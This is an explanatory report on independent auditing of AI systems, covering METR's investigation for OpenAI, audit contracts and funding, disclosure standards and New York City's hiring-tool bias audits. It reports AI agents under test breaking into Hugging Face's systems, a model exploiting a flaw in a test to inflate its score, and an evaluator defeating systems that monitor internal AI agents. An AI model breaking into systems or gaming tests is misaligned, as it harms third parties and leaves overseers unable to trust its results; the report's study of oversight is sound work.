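pymetrics' auditors had much stronger terms than ORCAA seems to have had, but many other researchers still objected when the company marketed the work as a third-party audit. The right to publish doesn't give an auditor any control over how the client describes the result. A contract could require the client to quote the scope alongside the finding, or to get the auditor's approval for any quotation.

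### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside groups to investigate: METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail.

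| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| People | Two METR staff, and one from Redwood Research on contract to METR |
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI |
| Period | June 26 to July 13, set by OpenAI |
| Out of scope | OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies |
| Data | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
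| Model access | None to the main model involved; access to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI used a broader search and supplied 1,196. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, wrote afterwards that the investigators' understanding of events "shifted greatly" once they had the fuller data. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, METR would probably have published a less accurate account without knowing it.

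The investigators checked whether the final set was complete by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor who depends on a company for records could use the same check, though it would have been stronger here if the messages had come from someone other than OpenAI.

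OpenAI said it refused access to the main model because it had shut the model down, and its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from running experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents. They also had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident, to analyse it. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them.

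OpenAI had a broad right to redact. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private report. To address this, METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers who trust METR can use this statement to judge whether the redactions matter without learning any secrets.

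METR doesn't take money from AI companies. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR accepts no compensation for evaluations. It is funded mainly by donations, which it refuses from employees of the leading AI companies. But it still depends on good relationships with those companies, as a footnote in the report on OpenAI acknowledges. The investigators knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. METR writes that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

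Of the 15 evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 were done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator who wants to examine an unreleased American model has to keep a good relationship with the company that built it.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting respected researchers but object that the company chose them and decided what they saw. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR itself wants outside experts to have more access, so that they can run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

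### Grading the investigation

Several groups have tried to write down what an outside evaluator needs. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions. The table applies them to METR's investigation, and the grades are a matter of judgement.

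| AEF-1 condition | At OpenAI | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Access: at least open-ended queries, ideally model internals | Transcripts with the models' full reasoning, but no queries to the main model | Partly met |
| Resources: enough computing power and time to explore | Generous computing power, but three people and six days | Partly met |
| Autonomy over scope, methods and presentation | Own methods, but agreed questions, dates set by OpenAI and broad redaction rights | Partly met |
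| Openness about methods | Detailed account of terms, data, redactions and limitations | Met |

AEF-1 is better suited to testing a model than to investigating a past event, so the lack of queries matters less here than it would in an ordinary evaluation. The shortage of time is harder to excuse, because nobody had to finish in six days and the investigators learned so much on the third visit that a fourth might well have been worthwhile.

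Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade audits by how much a reader can rely on them. Brundage heads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the organisation. At the fourth level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

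Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, meaning models no more than a year behind the most advanced. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, which requires more access to non-public information and an assessment of the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. METR's investigation probably belongs at level 1. The investigators saw a lot of non-public material, but OpenAI's safeguards were out of scope, so they couldn't assess the whole company.

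Adan and colleagues examine independence in terms of infrastructure. Under "power", their PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence) separates the authority to design an evaluation from control over the computers, data, funding and models it needs. An evaluator with a grant that lasts for the whole project controls that money, while one that uses a company's free credits has only partial control because the company can withdraw them. By that rule, METR's $400,000 of credits supported its analysis but gave it little independence, even though no money changed hands.

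Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve evaluation projects in Africa and to three joint tests by the international network of AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that evaluate AI. In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the infrastructure had at most partial independence. In each joint test, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, progressed from labelling data to designing tasks. In a 2025 test of AI agents, its researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis.

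The evidence comes from published documents. They don't record Kenya running any models, but that doesn't prove it couldn't have. Twelve projects are also too few to establish a firm rule. Still, the distinction is useful well beyond Africa. A company that invites outsiders to propose test questions, then runs the tests and reports the scores itself, gives up very little control.

### Who hires the auditors now

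Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would work in the companies' offices and could question staff and read internal documents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, count two trials so far. In the first, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An evaluator who could only send questions to a model from outside could not have tested those monitoring systems. The second trial was the investigation at OpenAI.

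Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said the company is "unilaterally committing" to the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend much tougher terms than METR had at OpenAI. Evaluators would work continuously, see whatever an employee doing the same job would see, and publish a detailed report at least quarterly. The company could redact only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluator would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. Serious concerns the company left unresolved would go to its board.

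They compare this with nuclear plants and banks, which have long admitted inspectors. In the United States, those inspectors have legal authority. A company that has unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators can presumably withdraw the commitment, and it would be most tempted to do so when an evaluator found something serious.

The White House has its own voluntary scheme. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord in September 2026 and have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of January 2027, they must also set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will start before the standards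 are due, so it isn't clear what they'll measure the companies against at first.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its law SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires the largest developers to "annually retain a third party" from 2028 to check independently whether they are meeting its requirements. These include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which gives the developer considerable influence over what the auditor checks, since the developer writes the framework. "Retain" also suggests an ordinary commercial contract, under which the developer picks and pays the auditor. Because the audits are annual, a developer that disliked its auditor could hire a different one the next year without having to dismiss the first.

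California regulates the auditors. Under SB 813, an organisation can earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, according to Kalkar and colleagues. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws could keep out the least competent auditors, but a company can still choose which approved auditor to use or, under SB 813, use none of them.

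| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Varies; METR takes no fee | The company, while the scheme is voluntary |
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | Presumably the company |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer, which must still have a yearly audit |
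| California SB 813 | Whoever wants an evaluation, from organisations the state has designated | Presumably whoever orders it | Presumably whoever orders it |
| California AB 1405 | The client, from registered auditors | Presumably the client | Presumably the client |

This is an inference from who does the hiring, and a contract or a later regulation could change it. In Connecticut, by contrast, a law passed in May 2026 lets the state select up to five organisations for a pilot scheme, in which they will assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets.

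### Should the company pay?

The case for letting companies hire their own auditors is mainly practical. A company is more likely to open its code to someone it has chosen and bound by contract. It can pick people who know the technology and agree on confidentiality rules before they see any secrets. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments can bring independent methods and additional expertise where appropriate. Wilson and colleagues' worry about unpaid work also applies, since an audit industry that can't charge its clients will stay small unless somebody else pays.

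Companies also have their own reasons to want thorough audits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that better access helps evaluators avoid false alarms as well as missed dangers. They also list drawbacks, mainly the risk of leaks and the staff time that outsiders take up. These drawbacks may help explain why companies limit access. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

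The main objection is that a paid auditor wants to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues also worry about companies shopping for favourable auditors, which can do damage even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a system has a serious flaw that each auditor has a 30% chance of missing. A company that hires one auditor has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it instead gets informal opinions from four auditors and hires one that found nothing, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, assuming the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. The three auditors it doesn't hire may never learn that they were part of a selection.

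Auditors with a reputation to protect have some reason to be strict, but only if a lenient audit is likely to come to light. With hiring tools, bringing this to light took several years and required a vendor willing to hand over millions of records. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of assessments could protect AI companies more than people. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examines the early hiring audits and the incentives behind them, and concludes that auditing won't produce accountability on its own. It recommends specific standards for audits, enforced by a regulator.

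### Pooled funds and assigned auditors

A company can fund an audit without paying its auditor directly. Under one arrangement, every developer above a certain size would pay a fixed levy into a common fund. An independent body would keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each company and pay the fee from the fund, whatever the auditor found. This would stop companies from choosing lenient auditors or punishing strict ones. Kalkar and colleagues favour separating who pays from who evaluates, without making taxpayers cover the cost. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

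The best evidence for not letting companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

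The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to measure than an AI company's safety, which two competent auditors could honestly disagree about. Still, the auditors' incentives are similar, and a trial with hiring tools would be fairly easy to run because impact ratios are as simple to recheck as smoke.

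Assigning auditors at random is harder for frontier AI because few organisations can do the work. METR alone has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A company may also be slower to trust an auditor it didn't choose, so the assigning body would need legal power to require access. Without that power, even a strict auditor with secure funding could be shown very little.

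Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. This could prevent a single company from picking its own tester, but it wouldn't help much if all the companies wanted lenient tests, unless people from outside the industry controlled the body.

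*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. An evaluator with no financial link to the company can still have strong views about what an audit will find. A pooled fund can reduce but not remove this problem by drawing on auditors with different outlooks.

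### Do companies act on the findings?

Even an audit with excellent terms achieves little if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's November 2026 study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, looks for public evidence that AI companies respond to outside findings. It covers all kinds of third-party evaluation, with or without the developer's cooperation. The researchers collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

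The researchers classed a minority of those findings, 211, as warnings, meaning unfavourable results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

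The 86% may include problems that companies fixed, because a response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that fixed the problem quietly, or fixed it in the next model without mentioning the evaluator, would count as not having responded.

Companies can have good reasons for such silence. An evaluator may report a problem privately and give the company time to fix it, as pymetrics' auditors agreed to do, so the published report may describe a problem that no longer exists. Describing a new safeguard in detail can help people get around it. A company may also have investigated a finding and concluded, perhaps correctly, that the evaluator was wrong. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings that received no public response, they would have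 acted on 57% of the significant findings, rather than the 14% that received one.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the true figure is closer to 14% or 57%, so a company that did nothing gets the same benefit of the doubt as one that fixed everything. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt and how after each embedded assessment, then report on its progress. If a fix is too sensitive to describe, the evaluator could repeat the original test and publish only whether the problem was still there.

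## How much published audits reveal about their methods

In its report on OpenAI, METR disclosed who had chosen the questions, which records the investigators saw and how much OpenAI could remove. Few published audits include this much detail. Readers deciding whether to trust an audit usually have only the auditor's account of it, and one missing detail can change what the result means.

### What a reader needs to know

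Several groups have drawn up lists of what evaluators should publish. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) bases its list on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for tests of whether a language model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. In 2026, the network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Best Practice*, and OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. Together, the four lists suggest nine things that an audit report should state.

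| What the report should state | How leaving it out can mislead |
|---|---|
| The claim tested | A hiring tool passes a test of equal selection rates, and a buyer assumes that it also picks good workers |
| The system's version and settings | The auditor tests a new version while most customers still run the old one |
| The auditor's access | Readers trust a clean result without knowing that the company picked the records |
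| The source and make-up of the audit data | A hospital hiring nurses relies on results from warehouse applicants |
| The procedure and scoring | A model gets credit for answers that it found by cheating |
| The uncertainty | One product looks better than another because of chance |
| Departures from the plan | The auditor tries ten cut-off scores and reports the one with the smallest gap |
| Funding and conflicts of interest | Readers don't learn that the auditor hopes for another contract |
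| The limits | Readers apply a finding about race and sex to disability |

Some of these omissions can change a result a lot. METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at first suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers discounted successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. In hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, letting models process ten times as much text improved their performance by up to 59%. A reader who doesn't know how much text a model was allowed to process can't tell whether a low score is due to the model's ability or to that limit.

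Chance affects scores even in simple tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

The lists differ most on funding and conflicts of interest. Audit Cards asks how the auditors got the job and who paid them, and ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. STREAM's checklist, the Network's document and OpenAI's list of six things to report don't mention either topic. The omission is understandable in STREAM, which is mainly for developers' reports on their own models, where the conflict is obvious, but it's harder to excuse in advice for outside evaluators. An evaluator could follow OpenAI's list in full without mentioning an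 arrangement like METR's free use of OpenAI's models.

They also differ on planning. The Network warns evaluators not to adjust their prompts using the same questions that produce the final score, and asks them to record every setting they tried. STREAM calls for a statement of what results would have disproved the developer's conclusion and whether the developer wrote this down beforehand. OpenAI's list covers the model's tools, its budget and checks for cheating, but not the margin of error.

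Most of this advice is about language models, which auditors test with a set of questions. Auditors of a hiring tool also have to report who the applicants were, when and where they applied, and how many had no recorded race or sex.

### What evaluators of advanced models publish

Staufer and colleagues checked 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025. Thirteen came from developers and seven from outside evaluators.

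| Information | Reports that gave at least some |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 of 20 |
| The evaluators' expertise | 12 of 20 |
| Access, computing power or time | 7 of 20 |
| Peer review or a quality check before publication | 4 of 20 |
| The evaluators' background | 3 of 20 |
| How the evaluators got the job, their conflicts or their contract | 3 of 20 |
| When the result would go out of date | 0 of 20 |

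The only three reports that covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts came from developers, and they mostly described the people hired to provide a human score for comparison. The seven outside reports, from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, all scored zero on this item, although their independence is the main reason to read them. Overall, outside reports were only slightly more complete than developers' reports, scoring about 1.0 against 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 2. This fits Reuel and colleagues' finding that outsiders left out most of the basic settings needed to repeat their tests.

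The researchers chose the 20 reports themselves and scored only whether each item appeared, so a careful evaluator who wrote little could score badly. The sample is also old, and METR's 2026 report on OpenAI would score much higher on access and conflicts of interest.

One expert told Staufer and colleagues that evaluators leave such details out because they're short of time or believe technical detail is enough. Evaluators are also seldom asked for more. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies the researchers examined, 8 called for disclosure about matters such as selection and payment, and only 2 called for disclosure about access and resources.

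### What New York City requires

New York City was the first place to make companies publish bias audits of commercial AI. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023, covers software that screens candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

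If the tool accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor also reports how many people were left out because their race or sex was unknown, and may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

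There is no pass mark, so an employer can post an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can miss bias elsewhere in the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test. If 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

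The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of real candidates, which can come from several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, which the rules define only as data that isn't historical. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

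The law does not require auditors to examine training data, because they can calculate impact ratios from the tool's decisions alone. It also puts its duties on employers, who mostly rent their tools from vendors. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reports that an early version would have applied to vendors, but the city changed this during a period of heavy lobbying. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) notes that a city has power over its own employers but not over software companies based elsewhere, and that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data. An audit can therefore show that a tool selects fewer Black applicants, but not whether unrepresentative training data is the reason.

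### Looking for the audits

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

This doesn't mean that the other employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have withheld a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) shows how much discretion employers have. The firm posted the results of an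 audit completed in May 2026 but reserved the right to say that the law doesn't cover its tool.

An employer with a poor result has a good reason not to post its audit, which could be used as evidence in a discrimination case. Such a case could cost much more than the fine for ignoring the law, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. This incentive may help explain why 96% of the impact ratios in the first batch of audits were above 0.8.

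*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the posted audits. The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits. Two of them worked for the ACLU, which had filed the complaint against Aon, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the 96% figure because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios.

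Basic facts were often missing. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they couldn't tell which jobs the audit covered. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare them.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear about which they used. Some of the test data was useless. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which gives every large group nearly the same result however biased the tool is. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

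### How a table can mislead

Even an audit of real applicants can be misleading. In the invented example below, employer A posts a table in which the auditor has pooled A's applicants with employer B's.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black | 500 | 180 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Race unknown | 300 | Not stated | Left out | Left out |

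The combined impact ratio of 0.90 could hide a much lower ratio at one employer. Employer A may have selected 250 of its 500 white applicants and 60 of its 200 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.60. Employer B would then have selected 150 of 500 white applicants and 120 of 300 Black applicants. The table would not show employer A's ratio to someone applying there.

Real audits offer little protection against this. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to share some results. The *HireVue 2023 Bias Report*, written by the auditor DCI Consulting Group and posted on Pfizer's website, does state that it combines results from several implementations. It also explains that the comparison group must have enough data across those implementations,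 so it isn't always the group with the highest selection rate.

The 300 people of unknown race could change the result as well. If x people have no recorded race, and a group has n known applicants of whom s were successful, Gerchick and colleagues calculate that the group's selection rate must lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Both figures assume that all the missing people belong to the group. The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper figure assumes that it selected them all. For Black applicants in the table, the figures are 180/800 (22.5%) and 480/800 (60%). If the white rate stays at 40%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.50.

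Those are extremes, but a much milder assumption would take the result below 0.8. Suppose 100 of the missing people are Black and the tool selected 10 of them, while 200 are white and it selected 80. The Black selection rate becomes 190/600, the white rate stays at 40%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.79.

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the real audits. Where the researchers could do the calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing people belonged to the group in question. If the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%. Both figures count ratios that could have been below 0.8 given the missing data, and the true number may be much lower. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing the selection rate for people of unknown race, which the law doesn't require.

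Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* discloses more than many audits about what it left out. It excluded applicants with missing or conflicting information on race or sex, and covered only the five job profiles with the most applications. It found "no evidence of disparate impact", and readers can tell from these disclosures that the finding doesn't cover job profiles with fewer applications.

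### Auditors and their verdicts

Groves and colleagues at two research organisations interviewed more than a dozen auditors and other experts in late 2023. The auditors had trouble getting data from the companies involved and had no clear standard for their role. The law did create a standard calculation, and some auditors said it had prompted companies to take more care with AI in general. One interviewee, whose company prepared clients for audits, said that later attempts could not improve without a first one.

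Some auditors check the vendor's figures instead of producing their own. BABL AI's *Eightfold Bias Audit Summary* (2025), which the trading firm Jump Trading posted, examines whether Eightfold, a hiring-software vendor, tested its own product properly and described the results accurately. Another company's website has what appears to be the same report, titled *Summary of Bias Audit Results 2025*. Financial auditors work in a similar way, checking books that the company has kept. This approach can work well if the auditor sees the underlying records, but applicants can't tell from a report about Eightfold how Jump Trading uses the tool.

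Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that its matching model passed BABL AI's latest audit, including the section on disparate impact. The law sets no pass mark, so the verdict depends on the auditor's own criteria. The page discloses that the fee is fixed and doesn't depend on the verdict. Gerchick and colleagues found that BABL AI also passed the model in 2023 and 2024, although most applicants' race or sex was missing from the data. They found no published BABL AI audit that ended in a fail, but this doesn't show that the firm was lenient, because a client that failed might not publish the result.

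### Who checks the checkers?

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had looked at 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026). The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the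 results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts many of these audits.

The department mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. Few applicants know when a tool has screened them, and those who do may struggle to complain. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and only 3 reached the right place. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

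In reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of posted audits. But it declined to look for violations without a complaint or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It is therefore still unlikely to catch an employer that posts nothing. The Comptroller said in a statement, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), that the department had the most trouble identifying these employers.

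The city has since passed New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Reasons to keep some things secret

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. If test questions appear online, developers may train new models on them, deliberately or by accident, making later scores unreliable. A detailed account of how an evaluator got past a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same. Vendors don't want to give competitors their code, and applicants haven't agreed to have their records published. Even a table of totals can expose someone if it shows that the only Native Hawaiian applicant was rejected.

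Most of these problems have partial solutions that still leave readers with something to check.

| Reason for secrecy | What to withhold | What the auditor can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions and gaming | Most of the test questions | Publish how it wrote and checked them, with a few examples |
| Dangerous details | Methods that would help an attacker | Give the full report to a government institute |
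| Trade secrets | Code and model weights | Run its own tests through a secure connection and publish the results |
| Privacy | Individual records and figures for very small groups | Publish totals and the number of people left out |

Keeping some questions secret also helps detect cheating. If a model scores 90% on published questions and 65% on equally hard secret ones, it was probably trained on the published set. ISED warns that evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of the questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material. The secret questions must also be kept from developers. FrontierMath's problems were private, but OpenAI had access to most of them.

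ISED also recommends different levels of detail for different readers. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments would get more sensitive information, and the developer would get details of the weaknesses it needs to fix. The public would then have to trust that the short version is fair. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body, such as an AI Safety Institute, see the withheld details and provide a statement for the public report.

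A second body could go further and repeat the test with the secret questions, which would expose invented results and many honest mistakes. It should also write some questions of its own, because repeating the test with the same questions wouldn't reveal that they were poor.

For hiring tools, Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place. A regulator could also receive a fuller version with confidential data. This would keep the data secret, but it would protect applicants only if the regulator had the staff and skill to check the reports. The Comptroller found 17 potential problems in public audits where the city's department had found one.

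Legal risk is harder to deal with. Wright and colleagues point out that an employer that posts an honest but unfavourable audit may invite a lawsuit it might have avoided by posting nothing. A "safe harbour" protecting employers from liability for what they disclose would encourage openness, but one that was too broad could deprive applicants of their best evidence of discrimination.

The government institutes in the Network haven't settled how much evaluators should share or how flexible a reporting template should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. More reporting also takes time that small auditors may not have. But these difficulties mostly concern test content and technical detail. An auditor can usually say who chose it, who paid, how long it had and what it was allowed to see without revealing test questions or helping an attacker.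 This information would take a few paragraphs, and it is what the reports in Staufer and colleagues' sample most often left out.

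## Inspecting training data directly

New York's bias audits cover only a hiring tool's decisions. An auditor who also has the training data can count who is in it, find out how they came to be included, and see who decided what counted as a good outcome.

### Comparing a dataset with a population

The Leeds supermarket chain's screening tool was trained on the staff records of London banks. To check that data, the auditor first names the reference population, in this case the people who apply for jobs at the chain rather than the British public. The auditor then chooses attributes to compare, such as age and sex, and gets each person's details from personnel files, from the people themselves or, failing that, by guessing. The auditor needs the complete dataset, say 10,000 people's records, because a vendor could pick a flattering extract, just as it could pick flattering audit records.

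| Age | Training data | Applicants in Leeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| 40 to 54 | 15% | 25% | 0.60 |
| 55 and over | 5% | 15% | 0.33 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps between the shares, ignoring their signs:

½ × (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20

This means 20% of the records, or 2,000 people, would have to change age group for the data to match the applicants. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two have no age group in common.

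The Kullback–Leibler divergence takes the logarithm of each group's ratio and averages it over the records:

0.80 ln(0.80/0.60) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.25) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.15) ≈ 0.10

It is also 0 for a perfect match, but it has no upper limit. Its value depends on the order of comparison. Starting from the applicants instead of the training data gives 0.12, so an auditor has to state the order used.

A missing group may not be apparent from a single number. If the data were 75% under 40, 25% aged 40 to 54 and had nobody older, the total variation distance would fall to 0.15, which looks like an improvement. The divergence would rise to 0.17, or to infinity if the two distributions were swapped in the calculation. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) describes a measure called diversity loss, which is 1 minus the lowest ratio in the table. It is 0.67 for the original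 data and 1 when a group is missing. It reflects only the worst-represented group, so the simplest solution is to publish the whole table.

If only one in ten of the 500 people aged 55 or over is a woman, the model has 50 older women to learn from. Even if the auditor set all 50 aside for testing, they could measure an error rate of 10% only to within about 8 percentage points. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024), in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, criticise fairness audits for not considering combinations of traits such as age and sex. New York's law is an exception because it covers combinations of sex and race.

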